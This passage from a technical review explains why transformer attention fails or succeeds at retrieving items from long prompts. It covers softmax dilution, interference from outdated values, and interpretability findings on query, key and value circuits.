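e^s / (e^s + (N − 1)e^(s−Δ)) = 1 / (1 + (N − 1)e^(−Δ))

The target gets half the weight when (N − 1)e^(−Δ) = 1, or Δ = ln(N − 1). For the target to get 90%, Δ must be about 2.2 larger.

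| Rivals | Margin needed for half the weight | Target's weight at a margin of 5 | Target's weight at a margin of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.6 | 0.597 | 0.995 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.129 | 0.957 |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 0.015 | 0.688 |
| 100,000 | 11.5 | 0.001 | 0.181 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 0.0001 | 0.022 |

The required margin grows slowly, by 2.3 for each tenfold increase in competing keys, but a head cannot increase its margin without limit. No score can exceed the length of the query times the length of the key, divided by √d, and once training ends the weights limit both lengths. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that if scores stay within a fixed range, every attention weight must shrink towards zero as items are added. If the gap between the highest and lowest scores is at most δ, no weight over N items can exceed e^δ/N. In the paper's experiment, a small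 model trained on sets of up to 16 items had flatter attention on larger sets.

We can't predict from the proof alone when a real model will fail, because that depends on the margin a trained head achieves. If scores could differ by 20, for example, the bound would have no practical effect until there were hundreds of millions of tokens.

Real rivals also have unequal scores, and those above the average add more to the rivals' total weight than those below it take away. If the scores follow a normal distribution with variance σ², the target's margin over the average rival has to be about σ²/2 larger than the table suggests, or 2 larger when the variance is 4. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) treats random scores more generally and reaches the same conclusion, that a growing number of tokens overwhelms any fixed gap. It also notes that benchmarks with strong, repeated cues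 make the necessary margin easy to achieve. A model that can find the one sentence containing an unusual phrase from the question may still fail when hundreds of passages discuss the same subject.

### Ten thousand documents in one prompt

In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured this dilution. They trained BlockSearch, a 0.6-billion-parameter model, to read a collection of documents and produce the four-digit code of the one that answered a query. Training prompts contained 256 documents, and test prompts up to 10,000, or about a million tokens. On queries from MS MARCO, a standard search dataset, the model gave the right code 95.8% of the time with about 45,000 tokens of documents and 0.2% of the time with a million.

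Tokens in a document could attend only to earlier tokens in the same document, so a document's keys did not depend on the rest of the collection. The position count restarted with each document, so no document had an advantage from its place in the prompt.

As the collection grew, the right document's share of the attention output in layer 19 fell from 0.91 to 0.01. The size of the output hardly changed, because the attention weights must add up to one and other documents took up the lost share. Yet at every collection size tested, individual heads gave the right document the top score more often than the model produced that document's code, so a query can rank the right document first without the model retrieving its content.

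The larger number of competing documents may not fully explain the drop from 0.91 to 0.01. At a fixed margin, a drop that large would require about a thousand times as many competitors. Going from 500 documents to 10,000 would lower the share only to about 0.34. This comparison is rough because a share of the output is not quite an attention weight, but it suggests that the margin also shrank. The heads' rankings also got worse as the collection grew. One possible cause is that the query, unlike the documents' keys, depends on information that earlier layers have gathered from the whole collection. If that information is already diluted, later layers use a worse query.

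Gollapudi and colleagues then multiplied the scores by a factor that grows with ln N. If the factor is c ln N, the margin becomes cΔ ln N, and the rivals' combined weight relative to the target's changes from about Ne^(−Δ) to N^(1−cΔ). When cΔ is greater than 1, this ratio shrinks as the collection grows. They also limited some layers to a selection of the documents, which reduces N. Together, the two changes raised accuracy at a million tokens from 0.2% to 20.0%. An attention sink, an extra option that absorbs unused weight, barely helped. This is expected, because a sink reduces every document's weight by the same proportion, leaving the ratios between them unchanged.

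An accuracy of 20% is poor, but a conventional search model built on the same base did no better. That model compares one vector for the query with one for each document, and its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 20.2%. The researchers had added 24 near misses to the collection for each query, so part of the decline comes from documents that resemble the right one, and sharper attention can't help when a wrong document has the highest score. MSA-4B, a model about seven times larger and trained for long contexts, fell from 93.8% to 16.0% on MS MARCO, although its developers had reported near-perfect scores on a synthetic test of finding one planted item.

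The same limit applies to functions that replace the softmax altogether. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) studies α-entmax, which gives a weight of exactly zero to scores that fall far enough below the best. When k keys share the top score, they receive all the weight once their margin reaches

k^(−(α−1)) / (α − 1)

α-entmax gives a single target all the weight if its score exceeds every rival's by at least 1 when α = 2, or 2 when α = 1.5, however many rivals there are. Softmax needs a margin of 13.8 to give the target half the weight against a million rivals. But if a rival leads the target by the margin α-entmax requires, α-entmax discards the target's value, while softmax leaves some of it in the read-out.

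### Rivals that share the cue

A few other keys can also draw attention away from the target if they match the query as well as it does. Psychologists call it proactive interference when earlier learning makes something newer harder to recall. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, adapted the idea for language models, using prompts made of streams of entries such as "visual art: Braque" and, later, "visual art: Pollock". Each of 46 categories received between 3 and 400 values in turn, mixed with updates to the others, and the model had to report the last value in every category.

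Accuracy fell steadily with the logarithm of the number of updates, in models of all sizes. At low and moderate levels of interference, most wrong answers were earlier values from the same category. Instructions to forget the earlier entries or focus on recent ones made little difference.

More updates also make a prompt longer. To separate the two effects, Wang and Sun kept the stream of updates fixed and changed how many categories the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick was almost perfect with two categories and scored below 5% with 46. Length can't explain this drop, but the test doesn't isolate the effect of more updates either, because the number of old values per category was also constant and giving 46 answers is harder than giving two.

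Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) used a cleaner control in *When Context Changes*, replacing updates with unrelated lines. Qwen2.5-7B was nearly perfect on long prompts without updates, but became less accurate as the number of old values increased in prompts of the same length. Of its 333 errors, 331 were old values of the right variable. GPT-4o and models with around 70 billion parameters handled more updates but still made errors with 64 old values, although they answered every matching 320-line control prompt correctly.

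The errors also indicate which part of the match fails. Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, gave 39 models the same kind of stream and asked for either the first or the last value in each category. With 300 values per category, average accuracy was about 25% for the first and 3% for the last. People usually show the opposite pattern, in which new material disrupts old more than the reverse. Chattaraj and Raj classified 9,753 errors on the last value, including some from models that had not completed every test. In 56.1% of these errors, the model gave another value from the right category, and in only 0.7% it gave a value from a wrong category. In another 42.5%, it gave no value.

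So when a model did answer, it had nearly always matched the category. It had failed to tell the latest entry from the earlier ones, and an entry's wording doesn't help with that. The causal mask adds to the difficulty because a model computes the key for "visual art: Braque" before it reads "visual art: Pollock". The older key therefore can't record that its entry is out of date, and only the newer key can indicate an update. Xie (2026) makes the related point in *Learning to Forget* that every entry in a standard key-value cache takes part in every attention computation, with no mechanism for suppressing particular ones.

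If two entries have the same content, only their distance from the query can separate their scores. Guo and colleagues work out the difference for rotary encoding. Let d_c be the distance to the current entry and d_o the longer distance to the old one. Subtracting one sum of cosines from the other gives

s_c − s_o = 2 Σ w_b sin(mθ_b + ψ_b) sin(δθ_b/2)

The sum runs over the rotating pairs b, m is the average of the two distances, and δ is the difference between them. For each pair, θ_b is its speed, w_b its strength and ψ_b its starting angle. Since sines can be negative, the nearer entry doesn't always score higher. Slow pairs add little to the difference between the two entries' scores. For example, a pair rotating at 0.001 radians per token contributes at most 2% of its strength when the entries are 20 tokens apart.

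Guo and colleagues also point out that old values can together outweigh the current one. If the current value has a margin of 2 over each of 64 old values, it receives about 10% of the weight and the old values share the rest. In their simplified one-layer model, the chance of copying a value equals its attention weight, so the model would give an old value about nine times out of ten. But no single old value has more than 1.4% of the weight. A model that always picks its strongest candidate would still answer correctly, unless the old values had enough in common for their contributions to add up. Having many old values therefore explains a weak signal better than a definite wrong answer.

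A model usually answers with an old value only if that value beats the current one on its own, and the errors in the test dialogues fit this. When the dialogue mentioned one old value again near the question, that value accounted for at least 94.5% of the old-value answers from Qwen and Llama. In another test, moving such a mention closer to the question without changing any of the messages raised Qwen's rate of old-value answers from 14.8% to 36.7%. GPT-4o gave no old values in either version.

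Models are better at retrieving one of several items that share a cue when the prompt includes a second cue that distinguishes them. Bajaj and colleagues placed five short episodes in a prompt, each with its own context token, an anchor shared by all five, and its own target. When they repeated one episode's context token and anchor at the end, all four transformers they tested gave the correct target the highest probability in most positions. Smaller peaks often remained at the other targets, whose episodes matched only the anchor. Disabling the heads that behaved most like induction heads often spread the probability more evenly over the five targets.

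Whether larger models resist interference is less clear. Wang and Sun found that they did. Among the models that Chattaraj and Raj tested, parameter count explained 49% of the variation in recall of the first value but a statistically insignificant 6% for the last. They suggest that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, may have obscured the relationship.

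Stronger models can handle the simplest version of the task but still make errors on harder versions. When prompts contained 256 old values and models could reason briefly, GPT-5 and Gemini answered all 36 of Guo and colleagues' prompts correctly, while GPT-4o gave old values on 32. Given logs of 2,048 operations that moved items among 16 slots, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 9 of 40 questions about the current state and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18, although nine of Opus's responses ran out of space. Both models answered all 40 correctly when the prompt stated the final state. The logs require a model to work out the state step by step, so an error could come from the reasoning rather than a failed match.

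### Changing the match inside a model

A model's answers alone cannot show what it matched, so Guo and colleagues also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to identify the current value from the open models' final-layer residual stream at the answer position. When Qwen gave an old value, the probe still assigned an average probability of 84.8% to the current one. For Llama, the figure was 82.2%. With shuffled labels, the probability was between 3.2% and 6.4%.

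This complicates the idea of a failed match. The probe read the place where the model forms its answer, not the cache slots of the old and new entries, so information about the current value must already have arrived there, and some head had presumably matched it. In Qwen, the old values' share of the attention on old and current values together was 19.4 percentage points higher for wrong answers than for right ones, after adjusting for prompt length.

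To test whether the match caused the errors, researchers took 120 prompts on which Qwen had failed and built a successful counterpart for each. The counterpart had the same values in the same places, but its earlier lines assigned theirs to other variables. The researchers then copied parts of the successful run into the failed one, a method called patching. Copying the keys of the old values closed 49.2% of the gap between the two runs in how strongly the model favoured the current answer. Copying the current value's key widened the gap by 21.3%. The problem was that the outdated keys matched too well, not that the current key matched too weakly. However, the old keys don't fully explain the errors, since about half the gap remained.

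In a test on the much smaller Pythia-160M, copying the current value's key from a successful run corrected 92.8% of failures when the question came immediately after the update. It corrected 8.7% when the rest of the dialogue, including a later mention of the old value, came before the question. Success depends on how much better this key matches the query than every other key in the prompt does, and later text can add keys that also match well.

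In the most direct test, Guo and colleagues added β to the current value's scores in selected heads and subtracted β from the old values' scores. This increases the margin between them by 2β, so β = 1 multiplies the ratio of their attention weights by about 7.4. When they adjusted β for each prompt, accuracy rose from 41.7% to 88.6% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 16.5% to 95.2% in Qwen2.5-3B. They did not edit the value vectors, so the stored content must have been good enough for most of these answers.

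This is more useful for diagnosing the errors than for fixing them, because the procedure used a program that had already identified the right value. Adding that value to the prompt as a reminder worked better than the procedure in the Qwen and Mistral models, but worse in the Llama models and Gemma. A fixed β also corrected only 13 of 491 old-value errors in Qwen2.5-14B.

Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, altered queries and keys in Gemma-9B as it processed prompts describing objects in boxes. They shifted the "binding ID", a component of the model's internal vectors that links an object to its box. Shifting the ID in the query redirected attention to a different box's contents and switched the answer in 47% of cases. Shifting it in the keys also redirected attention. Shifting it in both almost completely cancelled the effect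 on attention, and the answer switched in only 12% of cases, close to the rate for a random change. A bilinear score predicts this cancellation because it depends on how well the query and key agree. However, shifting only the keys at the box tokens moved attention without affecting the answer, so a change in attention does not always change the output.

### Models that ignore the question

In all of these experiments, the models had learned to use the question but found the wrong entry. The failed models in *State Space Attention* had a more basic problem, because their answers did not depend on the key in the question. They were ordinary transformers that could attend to the whole prompt. The researchers hid statements such as "VAR abc = 41" in 1,024-character children's stories and asked for the value of one variable. They tried 24 training recipes on four versions of the task, with three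 random seeds per version. The best recipe solved the task in six of its twelve runs.

The successful model correctly answered all 64 questions about eight passages, and the failed model correctly answered eight. The failed model gave the same answer to different questions about a passage. If each passage had eight questions with eight different answers, repeating one of those answers would get one question right per passage, or eight in total.

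Neither dilution nor interference explains this failure. In the bilinear form, it would happen if the scores depended on x_j but hardly at all on the part of x_i that names the variable. However, the researchers inferred the failure from the answers and did not report the attention weights for this comparison.

The models had enough storage space and a suitable attention formula for the task, but they had not learned how to use the query. Transformers given 998 million characters of language training before the retrieval task, instead of 73 million, solved all twelve cases under most of the recipes tried. With the shorter training, adding an auxiliary "source head" trained on the task's annotations had the same effect.

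A model can also learn a match that works only at one position in the text. In another test, the researchers hid a block of about 260 tokens in a text of about 8,000 and asked a question at the end that required several lookups within the block. They trained a transformer with full attention on prompts that alternated between having the block at the start and having it at a random position. Accuracy on the answer tokens was 99.9% when the block was at the start but 26.8% when it could be anywhere, even though the model could attend to every token in both cases. Chance level was about 25%.

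## What keys encode

The score formula determines how a head compares a query with a key, but training determines what information the two share. Dinh and colleagues propose that retrieval cues are keywords, and they tested this by deleting the keys of those words. Other researchers have traced individual lookups through a model step by step and found cues such as the previous word, a position in the text and a label meaning "first character". A key therefore often describes something other than its own word.

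### Keywords as retrieval cues

Under the encoding specificity principle, how well a cue retrieves a memory depends on how that memory was encoded. Suppose someone learns the word "jam" in a list about traffic. "Road" should then be a better cue for it than "breakfast", although both words are related to "jam".

Something similar happens within a single prompt. A token's key never changes once the model has read the token, so a later query can match it only on features the key already contains. For attention, the principle is true almost by construction because the score measures overlap, but it doesn't identify which features overlap.

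Dinh and colleagues hypothesise that the cues are distinctive words tied to the memory, such as "Alice" and "Cheshire" for *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. They cite earlier work by Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich, whose method for making a model forget a topic replaced the topic's keywords with generic placeholders. The model then became much worse at recalling facts about the topic.

To test the hypothesis, Dinh and colleagues used out-of-copyright books that seven language models had partly memorised. They moved a window through each book in steps of 30, gave the model 512 tokens and compared its next 40 tokens with the book. They kept only passages where the model's output contained the whole original continuation in the right order. Llama 3.1-8B produced 811 such passages from *Alice*, and Qwen2.5-14B produced 31 from *The Great Gatsby*. Neighbouring passages share most of their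 text, so the samples are not independent.

They then drew up three lists of 20 keywords for each book. For the first, GPT-4o picked expressions peculiar to the text. For the second, an existing explanation method called LXT ranked words by their influence on the model's output. For the third, the researchers found the entries in the model's key vectors that GPT-4o's keywords activated most, and collected the words that scored highest on those entries. For *Alice*, GPT-4o's list included "white rabbit" and "mock turtle", LXT's included "be", "might" and "in", and the researchers' included "dormouse", "whiskers" and "sneezing".

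In every model, one entry in one head's keys ranked far above the others across the books. Dinh and colleagues take this as evidence that the entry encodes contextual memory. But their ranking averages each entry's activation over keywords without subtracting its activation on other words, so an entry that is large for all words would also rank highly. The words their method found do look topical, which suggests the entries are at least somewhat selective.

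### Deleting keywords from memorised books

For the main test, the researchers set the keys of all listed words to zero in one to four heads, depending on the model. As a control, they did the same to an equal number of random non-keyword tokens. They chart the results relative to the undisturbed model.

In most models, zeroing keywords reduced verbatim recall more than zeroing random words. Zeroing the words on LXT's list reduced it most, but also made the output more repetitive and less like human writing. Dinh and colleagues point out that a list with common words causes many more deletions per passage, so the drop in recall probably reflects general damage as well as lost cues.

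The two Llama 2 models were the exceptions. Keywords had no clear advantage over random words, and recall was almost the same for all three lists. Dinh and colleagues attribute this to Llama 2's smaller vocabulary (32,000 tokens, compared with 128,256 for Llama 3.1), but they didn't test that explanation.

The result was strongest in OLMo 2, where the researchers zeroed keys in every head of every layer. Recall fell sharply when they zeroed the keys for keywords and hardly changed when they did the same for random words, so they conclude that the model relies almost exclusively on keywords. The difference within OLMo 2 is informative because both sets of words received the same treatment. It can't be compared with the results for the other models, where the researchers intervened on a few heads at most.

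Random tokens are also a weak control, because many tokens in ordinary prose are function words or punctuation, which contribute less to a passage's meaning than names do. A better control would use equally rare words from outside the list.

Even with that control, the experiment would not show whether a token acts as a cue or supplies content, because changing its key also changes how much of its value later positions receive. The next 40 tokens of *Alice* may well contain the name "Alice", and a model that can no longer read the name from the prompt may fail to copy it. Recall would then fall because the model had lost part of the answer.

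The deleted keys also come from the prompt, while the memorised continuation is stored in the model's weights. The experiment can therefore show that a model uses keywords in the prompt to recall a passage, but not that it stored the passage under those keywords.

### What a zeroed key does

Zeroing a key does not stop words from attending to it, although Dinh and colleagues describe their intervention as equivalent to no word attending to the keywords in the chosen heads. A zeroed key has a dot product of 0 with every query, and the softmax still gives a score of 0 some weight. In the three-item example, zeroing the first key changes the scores from 3, 1 and 0 to 0, 1 and 0, and the first item keeps 21% of the weight. To exclude it, the researchers would have had to set its score to minus infinity, as the causal mask does for later tokens.

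Zeroing a key can increase attention to it. The three sets of scores below differ only by a constant, so the first item initially gets the same weight in all three.

| Scores before | First item's weight | Scores after zeroing its key | First item's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 0 | 0.844 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.212 |
| 0, −2, −3 | 0.844 | 0, −2, −3 | 0.844 |
| −7, −9, −10 | 0.844 | 0, −9, −10 | more than 0.999 |

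The intervention's effect on attention depends on where a head's scores lie relative to zero, but Dinh and colleagues report only the effect on the output. The weak result for Llama 2 could mean that keywords matter little in that model, or that the intervention barely changed attention to them. In OLMo 2, some heads may have attended too much to the keywords instead of ignoring them. The random control doesn't rule this out, because the keys of rare names and common words may typically receive different scores.

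The keyword hypothesis may still be right. But to find out what a key encodes, researchers need to replace one cue with another and test whether the model gives the specific new answer they predicted.

### The previous word as a cue

The cue in an induction head is well understood. If a prompt contains the unrelated words "light cat table water" and later repeats "light cat", the head leads the model to predict "table".

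*Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (Ji-An, Benna and colleagues, 2024) describes two circuits that can do this. Earlier work had found both in small two-layer models without feed-forward blocks. Both circuits need a head in the first layer to prepare information for a head in the second. The first head's output becomes part of the second head's key in K-composition, or part of its query in Q-composition.

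| Step | K-composition | Q-composition |
|---|---|---|
| Where the first head writes | At the first "table" | At the second "cat" |
| What it searches for | The previous position | An earlier "cat" |
| What it copies | The word "cat" | The position of the first "cat" |
| Second head's query | The word "cat" | The position of the first "cat" |
| Key at the first "table" | The previous word, "cat" | Its own position, which matches a query for the position before it |
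| Value at the first "table" | The word "table" | The word "table" |

In K-composition, the key at "table" contains "cat" and the value contains "table", so a search for "cat" returns "table". In Q-composition, the key contains only a position. Both circuits give the same answer, so we can't tell from the model's behaviour which kind of key it used.

A key can contain information about an earlier word, which complicates finding cues by deleting the keys of particular words. In a K-composition circuit, the key at "rabbit" in "white rabbit" contains information about "white". Zeroing that key would interfere with a search for "white", but the researchers would record it as a deletion of "rabbit". Dinh and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't treat "white rabbit" as a single term, but it is also difficult to attribute a key's effect to a single word.

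### Induction heads and human recall

People who have learned a list and can recall it in any order show a similar pattern. After recalling one word, they tend to recall words that were near it in the list, and more often the words after it than those before it. Psychologists explain this with the contextual maintenance and retrieval model (CMR), in which the cue is a slowly changing context. After word i, the context is

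c_i = ρc_{i−1} + βu_i

where u_i is the contribution of the current word, β controls how quickly the context changes, and ρ keeps its length at 1. If the words contribute orthogonal vectors, ρ = √(1 − β²). With β = 0.7, contexts one, two and three words apart have dot products of about 0.71, 0.51 and 0.36, so neighbouring words have similar cues.

The model associates each word with the context just before it. During recall, it retrieves a word's old context, mixes it into the current context, and uses the result as the cue for the next word. When β = 1, the model recalls the list in order. When β = 0.7, it usually moves forward but sometimes skips words, as people do.

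Ji-An and colleagues show that this procedure closely resembles Q-composition. Retrieving a word's old context corresponds to the first head, which finds an earlier occurrence and copies its position, and searching with the updated context corresponds to the second head. CMR stores both associations as sums of outer products, so each lookup is attention without the softmax. Recall in CMR depends on how closely the current context matches the one in which the person learned the word, which gives encoding specificity a precise form. But the context changes gradually as people read the list, whereas a transformer's position vectors are fixed in advance.

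To test the resemblance, they gave twelve language models repeated sequences of random tokens and measured how each head's attention scores varied with distance from a token's earlier occurrence. Induction heads favoured tokens near that occurrence, and those after it over those before it. The researchers then fitted CMR's parameters to each head. For the 20 strongest induction heads, the average squared error was 0.11, compared with 1.0 for a bell-shaped curve with the same number of parameters. But CMR also fitted a head that attends to copies of the current token and isn't usually classed as an induction head. A good fit therefore describes where a head attends but doesn't identify the cue it uses.

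Some evidence suggests that these heads affect the output. Mistry, Bajaj and colleagues (2025) found in *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers* that GPT-2 models tend to continue a repeated sequence in its original order, and that this tendency disappears without the induction heads. Ji-An and colleagues removed the 10% of heads that CMR fitted best and tested the models on ordinary text. In most models, this reduced the benefit of earlier context more than removing random heads did. They caution that other heads can compensate for missing ones, and that the removed heads may have mattered for reasons unrelated to their resemblance to human memory.

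### Pointers, addresses and payloads

A model often needs more than the previous word. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) studies stories in which two characters may know different things. In one story, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model has to say what a character believes a container holds, or "unknown" if the character couldn't know.

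Researchers found a recurring pattern, which they call a lookback, in which a transformer copies one piece of information to two places. One copy, the address, is at an earlier token, next to the payload that the model may need later. The other copy, the pointer, is at the token where the model needs the payload. An attention head computes its query from the pointer and its key from the address, and the value carries the payload.

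Suppose the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the main model they studied, the answer involves two lookbacks:

1. The model gives each character, object and drink an ordering ID, a label for whether it came first or second among its kind. Carla is the second character, the cup the second object and coffee the second drink.
2. It copies the IDs of Carla and the cup to the token "coffee". There they form an address, and the ID "second drink" is the payload.
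3. When the model reads the question, it finds the IDs of Carla and the cup again and copies them to the last token of the prompt, where they form a pointer.
4. The pointer matches the address at "coffee", and the last token receives the ID "second drink".
5. This ID now serves as a pointer. It matches the same ID at "coffee", and the last token receives the word itself.

The model therefore uses the content it retrieves in step 4 as the cue in step 5. Prakash and colleagues point out that these lookups also differ from an induction head. An induction circuit copies a word only to the token after it, while a lookback copies the same reference both to the token that holds the content and to the token that later looks it up.

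The researchers tested each step by patching 80 pairs of stories. To test step 5, they used a second story in which Carla acts first and the drinks are different, so the correct answer is "tea". They copied the residual stream at the last token from this story into the original one. If the stream already contained the answer, the model should output "tea". If it contained only the ID "first drink", the model should look up the first drink in the original story and output "beer". The model output "beer" when they copied the stream at layers 34 to 52, and "tea" after layer 56. This change occurred in all 80 pairs.

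"Beer" is an informative answer because neither story would normally produce it. General damage to the model would be unlikely to cause it so consistently, and copying the other story's answer would give "tea".

To test the address and payload in step 2, the researchers paired each story with one that had the same two sentences in the opposite order. Each drink word then appeared in both stories, but with a different ID in each. When they replaced the residual stream at each drink word with the one at the same word in the other story, the answer changed from "coffee" to "beer". The replacement worked best at layers 33 to 38.

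They also swapped the original IDs at the characters and objects. This changed the answer at layers 20 to 34, but only if they kept the streams at the drinks fixed. Otherwise the pointer and the address changed together and still matched, so the model gave its original answer. Oh and Demberg found the same kind of cancellation with binding IDs.

A further lookback handles sentences such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions". With that sentence, the model should answer "coffee" rather than "unknown" when asked what Bob believes the cup contains. Changing the stream at the visibility sentence changed the answer at layers 10 to 23, and changing it at the question and answer tokens did so after layer 31. Between those ranges, the answer changed only when both places were changed together, as expected if the pointer and the address have to match. Prakash and colleagues suggest that the payload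 contains the observed character's ordering ID, but they cannot confirm this with a two-character story.

In these stories, the names are obvious keywords, and the model must use them to connect "Carla" in the question with "Carla" in the story. The key at "coffee" then matches on the order in which things appeared, so the keyword hypothesis describes at most one step in the retrieval.

These results come from models that can do the task. Llama-3-70B-Instruct answered 95% of questions correctly without visibility sentences and 92% with them, while Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 35% and 9% correctly. The patching experiments used only stories whose questions the model had answered correctly, so they describe successful retrieval and don't identify which lookback fails in weaker models.

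### Building the query in recurrent layers

Attention matches keys against queries, and some newer hybrid models compute much of the query outside attention. These models use attention in a minority of their layers. The rest are recurrent layers, which compress the earlier text into a fixed-size memory and update it with each token.

Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, investigated what these layers contribute to retrieval. They gave models a dictionary of eight pairs, such as "cherry=steel, mango=wood", and asked for the value of one key. Qwen3.5-9B, which has three recurrent layers for every attention layer, answered almost perfectly. When they cut the model off after each layer in turn, it performed no better than chance until they included layer 19, an attention layer.

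The three recurrent layers just before this attention layer determined which entry it selected. Zeng and colleagues ran the model on two prompts with the same dictionary but different questions, and copied these layers' output at the last token from one run to the other. In 99% of cases, the model then answered the question from the run that the output came from. Copying the output of any other group of recurrent layers had no effect.

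They then found that these recurrent layers prepare the query rather than the keys. When they computed the query without the layers and left the keys unchanged, the right entry received the most attention in only about half the prompts. It did so in every prompt when they instead computed the keys without the layers and left the query unchanged.

The cue comes from the recurrent layers' memory, which already holds information about which word the question asked for by the time the model reaches the end of the prompt. Copying that memory from the other prompt just before the last token also redirected 99% of answers, while copying the input to these layers at the last token redirected none.

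The dictionary keys seem to need less preparation. Removing the model's first three recurrent layers reduced accuracy to 1%, but replacing them with a fixed linear transformation of each token restored it to 100%. For this task, the layers only preserve which word is at each position. They do more for language in general, since the replacement raised perplexity from 10.6 to 44.7.

This study also shows why deletion can miss a cue. When Zeng and colleagues removed the layers that build the query, the next attention layer's weight on the right entry fell from 0.83 to 0.06, but accuracy stayed at 100% because later attention layers still found the answer. Yet copying the output of the layers that build the query redirected almost every answer, so those layers do affect retrieval. The weak result after zeroing keys in Llama 2 may likewise understate the keys' role.

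The computation occurs in more than one model. The researchers replaced the corresponding layers in Granite-4.0 with those from Qwen3.5-9B, using linear maps to translate between the two models' internal vectors. Granite's accuracy was 94% with Qwen's layers and 0% with nothing in their place. Putting Granite's layers into Qwen worked less well. In the two largest Qwen3.5 models, copying any single group of recurrent layers did not redirect the answer, but copying several groups together redirected 98% of answers in one model and 75% in the other.

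### Cues that the question doesn't contain

The question names the key in the dictionary task, but in *The Key Handoff* (Kale, Baser and Vishwanath, 2026) the model has to work it out. If a ball belongs to Alice and Alice is in the garden, the model can answer "Where is the ball?" only by first retrieving "Alice" and then searching for her location. Kale and colleagues call Alice a retrieval key, but the model carries this information at the end of the prompt and uses it to search, so in this report's terms it is a retrieval cue and belongs to the query.

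The researchers tested whether the model searches for Alice or for the line number where her location appears. They used two stories with 17 facts each. In the first, line 14 puts Alice in the office. In the second, Alice is in the garden, line 14 puts Bob in the kitchen, and Carol is in the hall. They copied the residual stream at the last token from the first story into the second. The model would favour "office" if the copied residual stream carried the finished answer, "garden" if it carried Alice as a cue, and "kitchen" if it carried a line number. "Hall" served as a baseline.

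In Nemotron-H, a hybrid with only four attention layers, the effect of Alice as a cue grew until the last attention layer. It collapsed across that layer, and the copied stream began to favour "office" instead. All twelve models, including ordinary transformers, had an attention layer where the cue's effect weakened and the answer's grew. In the hybrids, recurrent layers carried the cue to that layer, where a few attention heads did the search. Eight of these heads reproduced nearly the whole effect in Nemotron-H.

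The cue was mainly Alice, but her line number also mattered. When the researchers moved Alice to a new place in the second story, that place ranked first among seven candidates in 86% of Nemotron-H's cases. When they varied her line number independently, the figure was 39%, well above the 14% expected by chance.

This differs from the belief stories, where the model relied on order. Order is enough to tell two characters apart, but a name may be a more reliable cue when there are 17 facts. The studies also used different models, so the difference may not come from the task.

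Some hybrids can match a cue even after their last attention layer. Their recurrent memories are sums of outer products, like Kohonen's, except that older entries gradually fade. Kale and colleagues replaced the memories after the last attention layer with ones in which Alice and Bob had swapped places. In four of seven hybrids, this shifted the answer towards Alice's new location. In Nemotron-H, the swap multiplied the odds of "kitchen" over "garden" by 2.7. The model still usually answered "garden", because attention had already made it much more likely than "kitchen".

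These recurrent layers also retrieved by name more than by line. When the researchers put Alice's new location on a different person's line, Nemotron-H favoured the place linked to Alice over the place on her old line by a factor of 1.9. A model's design alone doesn't determine whether it has this ability, since Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 had it but the larger model NVIDIA derived it from did not. Nemotron-H showed no such effect when the stored values were numbers instead of places.

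## What values carry and when the content is there

When a query matches a key, the head reads the value at that position. But the value may be close to zero or lack the relevant fact. Whether it contains that fact depends on what the head's matrices extract, which tokens and layers came earlier, and what the software has kept in the cache.

### The OV circuit

Let a_ij be the attention weight that position i gives to position j, and let W_O be the head's output matrix. The head then adds

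Δx_i = Σ a_ij x_j W_V W_O

to the stream at position i, where the sum runs over every position j that i can search. W_V and W_O always act one after the other, so Elhage and colleagues treat their product as a single matrix, the core of the OV circuit.

Like the query-key matrix, the product of the value and output matrices has a low rank, so most directions of the residual stream at position j have no effect on what the head writes. A fact can therefore be present at a matched position without a particular head reading it.

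Two heads can also attend to the same word with opposite effects. *Query-Key and Output-Value Circuits* explains how to check this with the product W_E W_V W_O W_U, where W_E turns tokens into embeddings and W_U turns the residual stream into scores for the next token. Each entry estimates how attending to one token changes the score of a possible next token. In a copying head, the diagonal entries are large and positive, so attending to "Alice" makes "Alice" a more likely output. In a suppression head they are negative, so "Alice" becomes less likely. The calculation ignores the other layers, so it's most informative when the content is still in the form of the original embedding.

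The size of an update depends on the attention weight multiplied by the length of the transformed value. A position with 90% of the attention and a value of length 0.05 contributes 0.045. Another with 10% of the attention and a value of length 2 contributes 0.2, more than four times as much. *One Token Is Enough* (2026), a paper on diffusion language models, uses the general bound

‖Σ a_ij v_j‖ ≤ Σ a_ij ‖v_j‖

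to show that a head that attends mainly to short values must leave the residual stream almost unchanged.

Among ordinary tokens, attention weights are still a fair guide to how much each contributes to a head's output. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) reports that the values within a head have similar lengths, except for the value at the first token, which the paper models separately.

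### Words and context in a value

A value can describe the word at its position, the surrounding text, or both. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, measured this in Mistral-7B with cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for orthogonal ones. In layer 2, values of the same word at distant positions had a similarity of 0.77, while values of neighbouring words had a similarity of 0.01. In layer 16, the figures were 0.31 and 0.26. Early values therefore mostly identify the word, while values in the middle layers reflect the surrounding text almost as much as the word itself.

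For ordinary prediction, the model mainly used the part of a value that identifies the word. When Oskin kept only that part of each distant value, the model retained 84% of the benefit of reading those values, compared with 18% when he kept only the remainder, which comes from context.

These percentages come from predicting the text of one document, and other tasks may need the context more. In the belief stories that Prakash and colleagues studied, the first lookup at "coffee" had to return the label "second drink", which the word itself doesn't contain.

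### Attention sinks

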